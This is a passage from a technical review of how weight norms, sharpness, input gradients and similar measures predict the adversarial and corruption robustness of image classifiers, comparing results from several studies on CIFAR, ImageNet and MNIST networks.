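The strongest correlation in the table has the wrong sign. At a fixed architecture, a high Frobenius product went with a larger gap (0.37) but also with higher accuracy on attacked test images (0.22). This is possible because networks with large norms tended to be more robust on the training images, even though they lost more of that robustness on new images. Choosing the network with the smallest norm would therefore tend to give a small gap but slightly less robustness.

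Path norm's correlation of 0.02 hides two opposite trends. When only early stopping varied, ψ was −0.43, so the network with the lower path norm was usually more accurate under attack, as intended. For each of the other seven settings, ψ was positive, between 0.08 and 0.36. Path norm may therefore help in judging whether a run has gone on too long, but for most other choices a lower path norm tends to go with lower accuracy under attack.

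A study of untrained networks also found robust accuracy hard to predict. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, used 15 quick-to-compute measures, including the norm of the initial weights, to predict the trained performance of 6,466 small architectures. On CIFAR-10, all 15 together explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy but only 65% of the variation in accuracy under PGD, even with a perturbation limit of just 1/255. A model that used only the most important measure still explained 84% for clean accuracy, but under PGD the best single measure did worse than always predicting the average. The correlations between individual measures and accuracy also fell as the attacks became stronger.

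### The check on public models

Kim and colleagues also computed the measures for more than 100 networks from RobustBench, which other groups had trained with a wide range of methods and architectures. They again used the measures to predict the robust generalisation gap.

| Dataset and measure | All networks | Same architecture (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, path norm | 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.26 |
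| CIFAR-10, log product of Frobenius norms | 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, path norm | 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, log product of Frobenius norms | 0.17 | 0.30 ± 0.30 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the correlations are close to zero when all architectures are pooled and higher when only networks with the same architecture are compared, which supports the earlier finding. The increase from 0.09 to 0.55 is large, but such correlations are computed on small groups of networks. Even on CIFAR-10, where RobustBench then had 63 networks, only 15 shared the most common architecture. ImageNet had too few networks per architecture for this comparison.

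The weaker results on CIFAR-10 may have several causes. RobustBench does not record some training settings, such as early stopping, so Kim and colleagues could not hold them fixed. They suspect that differences in training data and activation function also affect the norms. In a ReLU network, scaling up one layer's weights and scaling down the next layer's to match leaves the outputs unchanged, but many recent networks use smoother activation functions, for which this is not true.

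### Measures that use the training images

Most of the strongest predictors in the experiment need training images as well as weights. The next table compares some of them with the two best norms. Sharpness here is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, so low sharpness means high flatness.

| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, similar training loss under attack | Robust accuracy, all networks |
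|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked training images | −0.78 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Probability margin on attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Sharpness under random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Sharpness under the worst weight change | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
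| Log product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The loss on attacked training images predicts both the gap and robust accuracy much better than any norm does. A lower loss usually comes with a larger gap but also higher robust accuracy. But the most robust networks had a loss between 0.5 and 1.0, and Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing it further can do harm.

Computing this loss requires attacking all 50,000 training images. Attacking the 10,000 test images takes a fifth of the computation and gives the robust accuracy directly, so the loss is a practical predictor only for someone who has no suitable test images.

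The input-gradient norm takes less computation, with only one gradient to compute per image. It measures how steeply the loss changes with the pixels of an unattacked training image, averaged over all images. It was the best predictor of the gap among networks with a similar training loss under attack, at −0.35 compared with 0.25 for path norm. On RobustBench it also predicted the gap consistently across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which no weight norm did.

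Steeper gradients went with smaller gaps, which may seem odd because a steep loss should make an attack easier. Networks with low local Lipschitz estimates, which measure how much the outputs change when PGD alters an image, also had larger gaps, even though they tended to be more accurate under attack. This fits More and colleagues' inequality, in which smoother networks have a larger minimum gap when they fit noisy labels equally well.

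A negative correlation with the gap does not justify making gradients steeper. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Wang, 2024) tested the opposite by penalising the input-gradient norm during training on ImageNet. This method reached 52% robust accuracy using 60% of the compute of a leading form of adversarial training, which reached 56%. It worked well only with smooth activation functions, not with ReLU. Because this experiment changed the gradients directly, it is better evidence about their effect on robust accuracy than the weak correlation of −0.17.

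Kim and colleagues also tested whether the other measures help predict the gap once the loss on attacked training images is known. For networks with a loss of at most 1.5, they fitted a linear formula to the gap using that loss and one other measure. The formula explained 86% of the variation with the least helpful measures, 87% or 88% with a weight norm or the parameter count, and 91% with the input-gradient norm, so the weights added very little. When they built a larger formula by adding the most useful measure at each step, none of the first four was a weight norm.

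The same kind of formula was much worse at predicting robust accuracy. With a norm or the parameter count, it explained 7% to 14% of the variation. The best second measure, the amount of random noise the weights can tolerate before accuracy on attacked images falls, raised this to 48%.

### The disagreement about flatness

These results seem to contradict Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They measured flatness by adding random noise to each layer's weights, up to half the length of the layer's weight vector, attacking the images again, and averaging the rise in the loss under attack over ten noise draws. Across their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this average had a linear correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, so flatter networks tended to be more robust. The correlation was only 0.54 when they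 used the worst weight change instead of the average over random ones.

For example, the baseline network misclassified 62.8% of attacked test images and had a sharpness of 1.21. Training with additional unlabelled images reduced these figures to 48.9% and 0.32. But replacing ReLU with a smooth function called SiLU reduced the error to 60.0% while raising the sharpness to 1.71.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of target. Both studies found that flatter networks tend to have higher robust accuracy, with Kim and colleagues reporting a correlation of −0.42 between this kind of sharpness and robust accuracy. But Stutz and colleagues found smaller gaps in flatter networks, while Kim and colleagues found larger ones (τ = −0.36). That correlation shrinks to −0.15 without the networks whose loss is above 1.5, so the mix of networks explains part of the difference.

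The high correlation of 0.85 is also partly due to the use of loss instead of error. A network can lower its loss under attack by being less confident in its wrong answers, without correcting any of them. Stutz and colleagues point out that this happens often when the loss is above 2.3, the value for random guessing among ten classes.

Flatness is closely related to the weight-based measures and, like them, is sensitive to the scale of the weights. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled their baseline network by factors of 2 and ½, a common measure of curvature changed from 1,990 to 505 and 7,936, respectively, although the network's robustness stayed the same. They avoided this problem by measuring flatness with noise proportional to each layer's weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows that the problem can return in practical approximations of flatness. It examines one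 that other researchers had turned into a robustness guarantee, and finds that its value can change when the network's function does not.

### Effective dimensionality

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, proposed a different summary of the curvature. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions in the space of weights. The effective dimensionality is

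N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where z is a positive constant. A direction with λ much larger than z counts as almost 1, and one with λ much smaller than z as almost 0. With z = 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.50. The sum is therefore a rough count of the directions that the data have pinned down.

For public networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, lower effective dimensionality generally went with higher relative accuracy, which is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. The main exceptions were the ResNet family on ImageNet and the VGG family on the CIFAR datasets. The researchers also trained ResNet18 and two wide ResNets with several of the methods from Kim and colleagues' experiment. After they removed outliers, a straight-line fit on effective dimensionality explained at least 73% of the variation in relative accuracy for each architecture.

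It is not fair to compare that result with the seemingly much weaker ones for weight norms, because the targets differ. Relative accuracy is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so it can favour a worse network. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 45% under attack scores 0.50, while one with 60% and 36% scores 0.60. For AutoAttack, Khachaturov and Mullins also counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five, which is lenient when there are only ten classes. In the training experiment, standard training gave the highest dimensionality in nearly all cases, so the contrast between standard and adversarial training may account for much of the fit. They did not test any weight norm on the same networks. Their measure also uses labelled test images, and anyone who has those can measure robustness directly by running an attack.

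### Fisher information

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure sensitivity to the pixels instead of the weights. For an image x, let p_k be the probability that the network gives to class k, and let g_k be the gradient of log p_k with respect to the pixels. The Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = Σ p_k g_k g_kᵀ.

A small change δ to the image shifts the predicted probabilities by about ½δᵀF(x)δ, measured as a KL divergence. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) therefore measures sensitivity in the most damaging direction, and its average over the images is the robustness measure. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on this measure that contains the product of the layers' squared spectral norms. The measure replaces that product's worst case over all inputs with a measurement on real images.

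The CIFAR-10 comparison covers only four networks. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes a network misclassify. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change to an image that causes such an error.

| Network | Fisher measure | Lipschitz estimate | PGD success | Carlini–Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 0.47 | 94.8% | 54.6% |
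| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 89.2% | 23.0% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 97.0% | 39.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 56.0% | 14.3% |

The Fisher measure has a τ of 0.67 with Carlini–Wagner success and 0.33 with PGD success. The simpler Lipschitz estimate ranks the four networks identically, so its scores are the same. A second version, which averages the inverse of the eigenvalue, matches the Carlini–Wagner ranking perfectly, but four networks form only six pairs. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because training and testing used different attacks, but a measure meant to be independent of the attack should work despite that difference.

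Multiplying all class scores by a large number makes the network extremely confident, which can push the Fisher measure towards zero without changing any prediction. The measure is also slow: on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, computing it took about three times as long as running 20-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues did not include weight norms or run the RobustBench models, so nobody yet knows whether the Fisher measure predicts any target better than the norms do.

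### Other attacks and later studies

Kim and colleagues' main results use 10-step PGD, which can overestimate robustness. They estimate that running AutoAttack on all their networks would have taken at least a year on six GPUs. For 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, they calculated the gap with both attacks and found that the two values were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. This suggests a stronger attack would leave most of the gap rankings intact. It is weaker evidence for networks trained with a single attack step, which can fail suddenly against multi-step attacks.

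The choice of budget may matter more. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluated 30 defences under four ways of limiting the size of the change to the input. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against L∞ attacks, ranked first under L∞ but in the bottom half under the other three. No single number computed from the weights could match both rankings, so the correlations for L∞ at 8/255 may not hold for L2 attacks.

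Later work has not settled these questions. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) tests more than 10,000 networks under data shift rather than adversarial attack. *S2O* (2026) derives a new bound on robust generalisation from correlations between weights and uses it to improve adversarial training, which is a different task from ranking trained networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a τ of 0.82 between RDI, a quick data-based metric, and AutoAttack results. That figure comes from ten leading RobustBench networks, each measured with five random seeds, and repeated measurements of the same networks provide little evidence of how RDI would rank others.

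## Do they predict robustness to corrupted images?

Weight norms are poor predictors of how much accuracy a network loses on corrupted images. In the main test, choosing the network with the smallest norm gave worse results on average than choosing at random.

Nakai and colleagues ran this test on nearly 13,000 convolutional networks of three architectures: a three-layer network called SimpleCNN, ResNetV2-32, and Network in Network (NiN). They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and for NiN also the depth and width. They trained each network for 100 epochs on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the other 20% for validation.

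They computed 40 measures before looking at any corrupted images. Then they measured accuracy on the clean test set, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, which turns each test image into a sequence of slightly perturbed versions. The measures include many norms, but not the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio or sparsity.

The experiments cover fewer types of corruption than readers might expect from the names of these test sets. The main correlations use CIFAR-10-P sequences with only medium-severity Gaussian noise, and a later experiment uses CIFAR-10-C images, again with Gaussian noise. The results may not hold for fog, blur or JPEG compression.

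### Clean gap and corruption gap

The table gives Ψ, which here is the average τ over all groups of networks that differ in a single setting. Both targets are gaps, so a measure that works as intended has positive values. The corruption gap in the table is for CIFAR-10-C.

| Measure | NiN, clean gap | NiN, corruption gap | ResNetV2-32, clean gap | ResNetV2-32, corruption gap | SimpleCNN, clean gap | SimpleCNN, corruption gap |
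|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mean spectral norm | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Log product of Frobenius norms | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

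The parameter norm is the length of the vector of all weights. Nakai and colleagues call the fourth measure "path norm", but for these networks they computed the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms. Their results therefore don't show whether the real path norm, one of the better weight-based predictors of the other gaps, also predicts the corruption gap.

On NiN, only the parameter norm, the mean spectral norm and the log Frobenius product change sign, from the intended sign for the clean gap to the wrong one for the corruption gap, although the mean spectral norm is close to zero in both cases. On ResNetV2-32, only distance from initialisation changes sign, from wrong to right. On SimpleCNN, the parameter norm changes negligibly, from 0.006 to −0.0003. With CIFAR-10-P as the target, every measure in the table has the same sign as with CIFAR-10-C.

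The highest value in the table, 0.30, was probably computed from few networks. One of the norm and margin measures, apparently the log Frobenius product, was available for only 43 of the 582 groups of ResNetV2-32 networks. The near-zero values for SimpleCNN are weak evidence against norms in particular, because the best of all 40 measures reached only 0.08 there, compared with 0.44 on NiN.

The best measure was the inverse of the margin, again using the 10th percentile over the training images. Dividing the parameter norm by the same margin gave −0.08. The margin was informative for these networks, but combining it with a norm, as the generalisation bounds do, removed the benefit.

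### Weight decay reverses the trend

The averages hide a more consistent reversal. The next table gives the correlations for the parameter norm when only weight decay varied.

| Architecture | Clean gap | Corruption gap, CIFAR-10-C | Corruption gap, CIFAR-10-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 0.30 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| ResNetV2-32 | 0.38 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| SimpleCNN | 0.21 | −0.03 | −0.18 |

On all three architectures, a smaller norm tended to go with a smaller clean gap but a larger corruption gap. The product of spectral norms showed nearly the same pattern. Stronger weight decay probably helped on clean images and hurt on noisy ones, and because weight decay shrinks the weights, the norms reflected how much of it each network had received. The norm would therefore be a useful guide for tuning weight decay on clean images, but would mislead someone tuning it for corrupted ones.

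Distance from initialisation behaves differently, and ResNetV2-32 shows why its correlation with the corruption gap can mislead. The corruption gap is the sum of two parts:

training accuracy − corrupted accuracy = (training accuracy − clean test accuracy) + (clean test accuracy − corrupted accuracy).

The corruption gap consists of the clean gap and the further accuracy lost when images are corrupted. When only the learning rate varied, distance from initialisation had a correlation of −0.68 with the clean gap and 0.83 with the further loss. These nearly cancelled, leaving a correlation of 0.09 with the whole corruption gap. Networks that had moved further from their starting point did better on clean images but lost more accuracy when the images were corrupted. Some of this extra loss may be unavoidable, because a network with higher clean accuracy has more accuracy to lose.

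Nakai and colleagues also report results for the second part alone, which removes the influence of training accuracy. Correlations with it are generally weaker, and the results for norms differ between architectures. For the parameter norm, Ψ is −0.27 on NiN and 0.11 on ResNetV2-32.

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Nakai and colleagues did not train all their networks to the same loss, so some of these correlations may reflect only how closely the networks fit the training images.

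### Which comparisons are reliable?

Nakai and colleagues also computed sign-errors, the shares of pairs that a measure ordered wrongly. For NiN on CIFAR-10-C, the measures' reliability depended strongly on which setting differed. When the learning rate differed, many measures had mean sign-errors close to 0.5 (chance level) or higher. When weight decay differed, more of them had low sign-errors, including several based on sharpness and on calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy).

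The average correlations show less contrast. For the standard sharpness measure on NiN, ψ was 0.34 when the learning rate varied and 0.33 when weight decay varied. The two methods use different pairs of networks, since the sign-errors also include pairs with different random seeds and exclude pairs whose gaps are too close to tell apart.

The norms did not show the improvement for weight decay. The parameter norm on NiN, for example, had a correlation of −0.31. This corresponds to a sign-error of about 0.66 before the noise filter, meaning that the norm ordered about two thirds of these pairs wrongly.

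### Choosing a network

The selection test used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest corruption gap. All networks in a set shared an architecture and a training sweep. The table gives the normalised regret, so lower is better. The loss limit of 0.01 in the main analysis kept about three quarters of the networks.

| Rule for choosing | Mean regret, loss at most 0.01 | Mean regret, no loss limit |
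|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness times distance from initialisation | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Lowest input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Highest clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Lowest inverse margin | 0.195 | 0.303 |
| Fewest parameters | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Lowest log product of Frobenius norms | 0.435 | 0.153 |
| Lowest mean spectral norm | 0.509 | 0.337 |
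| Lowest parameter norm | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Lowest product of spectral norms | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| Lowest distance from initialisation | 0.753 | 0.590 |

With the loss limit, all five norms did worse than chance. Distance from initialisation was the worst of the 40 measures, although it is part of the best one, which is the largest rise in the loss over several draws of random noise added to the weights, multiplied by the average distance the weights have moved. Multiplying by the size of the weights instead gave almost the same regret, 0.148, so most of the useful information must come from the rise in the loss.

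Clean validation accuracy predicted robustness nearly as well as the sharpness measure. The 95% intervals are 0.084 to 0.188 for sharpness and 0.111 to 0.255 for validation accuracy, and they are probably too narrow because some sets share networks. So there is no clear evidence that sharpness is a better predictor than accuracy on held-out clean images, which most people already measure.

On all three architectures, networks with smaller input gradients tended to have smaller corruption gaps (Ψ between 0.05 and 0.32). In Kim and colleagues' experiment, networks with larger input gradients tended to have smaller robust generalisation gaps, so a rule learned from one of these gaps would fail to predict the other.

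The results depend on the loss limit, which Nakai and colleagues had not fixed in advance. Without the limit (right-hand column), four of the five norms beat random choice, and the log Frobenius product is among the better measures, although it was available for only 22 of the 28 sets in that analysis.

This improvement probably does not count in favour of norms. A network that has learned nothing gets about 10% of images right whether they are clean or corrupted, so its corruption gap is close to zero. If a set contains such networks, or others that barely fit the training images, a rule that favours small weights may score well by choosing them. The regret of clean validation accuracy rises from 0.178 to 0.300 when the limit is removed, as expected if many of the smallest gaps belong to inaccurate networks. Nakai and colleagues did not test how well the measures select for accuracy on corrupted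 images.

For each set, they also took the measure that had worked best for CIFAR-10-C on the other sets and used it to pick a network for CIFAR-10-P. The regret was 0.196, compared with 0.377 for random choice. Choosing the measure that had worked best on clean images did slightly better, at 0.159. The results were similar when they used CIFAR-10-P to choose a measure for CIFAR-10-C, so labelled examples of one kind of corruption were no better than clean images for choosing a measure for the other.

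All of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks on one dataset. Nakai and colleagues do not claim that their rankings hold for transformers, larger datasets, natural changes in the images or training with heavy data augmentation.

### Simplicity of the function

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured the complexity of the function a network computes rather than of its weights. Their measure compares the network's sensitivity to low frequencies (gradual changes across an image) with its sensitivity to high frequencies (fine details).

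To compute the ratio, they take two images from different classes and gradually blend the low-frequency part of one into the other. They add up the changes in the class score along the way and divide by the distance between the two low-frequency parts. Then they do the same for the high frequencies and divide the low-frequency result by the high-frequency result. A high ratio means the network depends more on low frequencies, which they interpret as a sign that it computes a simpler function. Two networks with different weights but the same outputs would have the same ratio.

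They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, on CIFAR-10. In the two ResNet versions, they replaced ReLU with a smoother function controlled by a parameter β, where β = 1 is ordinary ReLU and lower values are smoother. The table shows results for the smaller ResNet. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set with the same ten classes. The CIFAR-10-C column is an average over nine corruptions of medium severity.

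| β | Low-to-high frequency ratio | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 90.9% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.4% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.3% | 78.6% | 26.6% |

The simplest of these functions did best on the new test images and worst under PGD. The third model, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern when Chang and colleagues rescaled its normalisation layers. Its simplest setting had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 (94.7%) and the lowest under PGD (17.3%). Its most complex setting had 32.5% accuracy under PGD.

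Both sides have exceptions. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the transformer had its best average score with a slightly more complex function than the original. Under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients, the smaller ResNet did best at β = 0.9 and the transformer at its original setting.

The attack results also need caution, because the attacks were probably far from finding the most damaging changes to the images. None of these networks had adversarial training, and networks with standard training usually have almost no accuracy left under a strong attack at this budget (0.03, close to 8/255). BIM repeats the one-step attack FGSM in smaller steps and should normally do more damage, but it left the original ResNet with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% under FGSM. Smoother networks may look less robust partly because their gradients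 are easier for an attack to follow.

Both ResNets had their highest average accuracy on corrupted images with a moderate amount of simplicity, at β = 0.8, while the transformer did best without any change. Chang and colleagues suggest that corruptions affect a wide range of frequencies, so relying too heavily on the low ones stops helping. The effect also varied widely between corruptions. Going from β = 1 to 0.7 raised the smaller ResNet's accuracy on blurred images from 92.3% to 93.9%, but lowered it from 38.6% to 26.2% on images with shot noise, the grain that appears in low light.

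## Does a low Frobenius-to-spectral ratio make a network more robust or less?

Lowering the ratio while holding the Frobenius norm fixed makes a layer more sensitive to attack, because more of its weight lies in the strongest direction. If the spectral norm is held fixed instead, a lower ratio leaves worst-case sensitivity unchanged and lowers the generalisation bounds. Much of the apparent disagreement about the ratio comes from studies that controlled different norms or perturbed different things.

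### Two ways to lower the ratio

A layer with a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 2 has a ratio of 10²/2² = 25. Two simple changes would each lower it to 4.

| Layer | Ratio | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Lower ratio, same Frobenius norm | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Lower ratio, same spectral norm | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the ratio falls while the Frobenius norm stays fixed, the most the layer can magnify a change rises from 2 times to 5. If the ratio falls while the spectral norm stays fixed, that maximum stays at 2, and the layer has less total weight for storing details of the training set.

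Depth makes the difference much larger. The capacity term in Neyshabur and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bound is the product of the squared spectral norms times the summed ratio, divided by the squared margin. For d identical layers with ratio s and a fixed margin, it is proportional to

- S^{2d} · d · s if every layer has a fixed spectral norm S,
- (F²/s)^d · d · s = F^{2d} · d · s^{1−d} if every layer has a fixed Frobenius norm F.

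The capacity term therefore scales as s if the spectral norms are fixed and as s^{1−d} if the Frobenius norms are fixed. With eight layers, lowering the ratio from 25 to 4 divides the term by 6.25 in the first case and multiplies it by about 373,000 in the second. The safe radius around each image, which depends on the spectral norms and the margin, stays the same in the first case and becomes about 1,500 times smaller in the second.

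Training rarely fixes either norm exactly. Weight decay limits the Frobenius norm, while spectral normalisation fixes the spectral norm by dividing each matrix by its largest singular value. In Jiang and colleagues' grid, higher learning rates changed both norms. The resulting networks had smaller generalisation gaps on clean images, but their larger spectral norms mean a smaller safe radius for any given margin.

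### Separating structure from scale

Rescaling a layer changes its sensitivity but not its ratio, so no measure of structure can determine sensitivity without some information about scale. Barsbey and colleagues therefore bound each layer's sensitivity by a structure factor times the Frobenius norm. For singular directions, their theorem is

‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − t)/(1 − b)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

Here h is the width of the layer, k is the number of singular values that count as dominant, and t is the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside those k. The spread b is defined so that the smallest dominant value is 1 − b times the largest. If the singular values are 10, 2, 1 and 1 and k is 2, then t is 1/7 and b is 0.8. If they are 6, 6, 1 and 1, t is still 1/7 but b is 0. The bound rises when fewer directions dominate or when one dominant direction is much stronger than the others.

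This upper bound is loose. For a layer of width 100 with a Frobenius norm of 10 and four equal nonzero singular values, it gives 25, while the true spectral norm is 5. A higher upper bound also doesn't prove that the spectral norm itself is higher. But Barsbey and colleagues prove a lower bound too:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − h·t²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

For the same layer it gives exactly 5, and for 25 equal singular values it gives 2, as in the table above. So if t is small enough, concentrating the weight in fewer directions at a fixed Frobenius norm forces the spectral norm up.

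A similar version of the theorem covers L∞ attacks on layers in which a few neurons dominate. A neuron's output can change by at most the attack budget times the sum of its absolute weights, and the layer's sensitivity is the largest such sum. At a fixed Frobenius norm, the bound on this largest sum rises when fewer neurons hold most of the weight. It falls when each neuron relies on only a few of its inputs, so sparsity of individual weights can have the opposite effect.

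A low ratio means that a few directions dominate a layer's weight matrix, but it doesn't show whether a few neurons do. A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and one with rows (√2, √2) and (0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 2 and a ratio of 1. Yet if every input changes by 1, the output of a neuron can change by 2 in the first matrix and by 2.83 in the second. Having few active neurons does limit the ratio, because a layer with only k active neurons has a rank of at most k, and its ratio can't exceed its rank.

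To get from layers to a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds together and correct for the mismatch between the strongest directions of successive layers. For two classes and the logistic loss, they then show that

adversarial robustness gap ≤ attack budget × Lipschitz bound × norm of the final layer's weights.

The test used handwritten digits from MNIST, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. The networks had two hidden layers of 300 neurons, and only the rank of those layers varied. The bound was about ten times larger than the measured robustness gap, but the two had a correlation of 0.947, so networks with a higher bound tended to be less robust to the attack.

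This is a much easier test than Kim and colleagues' grid, where the product of spectral norms was nearly useless for predicting a different target, the robust generalisation gap. When only rank varies, any quantity that follows rank closely will do well. A more informative check measured how far the hidden representations of 1,000 test images moved relative to the size of the attack. Both the average and the maximum of this ratio rose with the global bound, so in these networks the bound reflected sensitivity on real images and not just a theoretical worst case.

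### Concentrating the weight at a fixed Frobenius norm

To isolate the effect of structure, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST and added a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This penalty favours a few large singular values over many small ones. It would also shrink the weights, so they rescaled the layer to the same Frobenius norm after every update.

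Stronger penalties concentrated the singular values more. The resulting networks kept more of their clean accuracy when the researchers deleted the weaker directions, as the compression argument predicts, but their accuracy under attack fell sharply.

They also found that the attacks lined up with the dominant direction, and that the attacks' effect inside the network grew relative to the representation of the original image, as expected if a dominant direction is the cause. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, attacks on an ordinary network used all of its 20 strongest directions, while attacks on the concentrated network focused on a few. In one example, PGD had settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack with access only to the network's outputs found the same weakness after about 200 steps, by trying random changes and moving towards the ones that raised the loss.

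The effect also appeared in networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed Frobenius norms. One set of networks had low-rank layers, which concentrated the singular values. Another was trained with group lasso, a penalty on the sum of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, which concentrated the weight in a few neurons. Accuracy under attack fell in both sets. It also fell as a fraction of clean accuracy, so worse classification in general doesn't explain the result.

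In ResNet18, Barsbey and colleagues used ordinary weight decay instead of fixing the Frobenius norm. They made the group lasso scale-invariant so that it wouldn't simply shrink the weights. More concentrated networks were again less robust overall. However, a very weak neuron penalty slightly improved robustness in ResNet18 and a wide ResNet, though not in VGG16.

For networks with standard training, they used a quarter of the usual attack budgets, which is 2/255 for L∞ attacks. At the full budget, these networks classify too few images correctly to allow a useful comparison. A vision transformer trained without attacked images classified 11.1% of images correctly at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and none at 8/255.

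### Adversarial training, transformers and transfer

Barsbey and colleagues used adversarial training, with batches in which half of the images were attacked, and tested the networks at the full attack budgets. All the networks became more robust, but the concentrated ones still trailed the others by a similar relative amount.

The clearest numbers come from transformers. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers pre-trained on ImageNet, using increasingly strong penalties that concentrate the weight in a few neurons. They fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and the related Swin Transformer on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

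| Penalty strength | ViT, clean accuracy | ViT, robust accuracy | Swin, clean accuracy | Swin, robust accuracy | Swin, adversarial robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% | 0.517 |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% | 0.530 |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% | 0.554 |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% | 0.726 |
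| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% | 0.792 |

From the weakest to the strongest penalty setting, the Swin Transformer lost 30.1 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy, so checking clean accuracy alone would have shown little harm. Robust accuracy and the adversarial robustness gap agree here, though they don't always. Weak penalties did little harm, so a small amount of concentration may be acceptable.

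The weakness can carry over from a pre-trained network to a classifier built on it. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with various penalties, then froze all but the final layer, which they replaced and trained on CIFAR-10. The more concentrated the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was, even though they used no penalty when training on CIFAR-10. The same problem appeared in CLIP when they fine-tuned it with the penalty on one set of captioned photographs and tested it on ImageNet without further training.

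### One change that fools many images

A universal adversarial example is a single change that causes errors on many images. The theory suggests that concentration should make such changes easier to find, because a dominant direction in the weights is the same for every image. A larger Frobenius norm should make the network more sensitive without creating such a shared direction.

Barsbey and colleagues tested this with two sets of fully connected networks. In one, they held the Frobenius norm fixed and increased the neuron penalty. In the other, they used no penalty and fixed the Frobenius norm at increasingly large values. Both changes reduced robustness to ordinary attacks, but only increasing the penalty made the networks more vulnerable to universal ones. ResNet18 gave similar results.

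The larger norms must have acted through training, since rescaling a finished ReLU network without offsets changes no prediction.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction, changing the attack used in training and observing the effect on the weights. Networks trained against universal adversarial examples had a much smaller spread among their dominant neurons than networks trained against ordinary ones. Because the researchers controlled the attack, this result is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

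### When a penalty also shrinks the weights

Ordinary group lasso both concentrates the weight in fewer neurons and shrinks it, which Barsbey and colleagues describe as a "tug-of-war". On ResNet18, very weak penalties raised robustness, apparently because shrinking the weights helped more than concentrating them hurt. As the penalty grew, the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit of smaller weights, and robustness fell.

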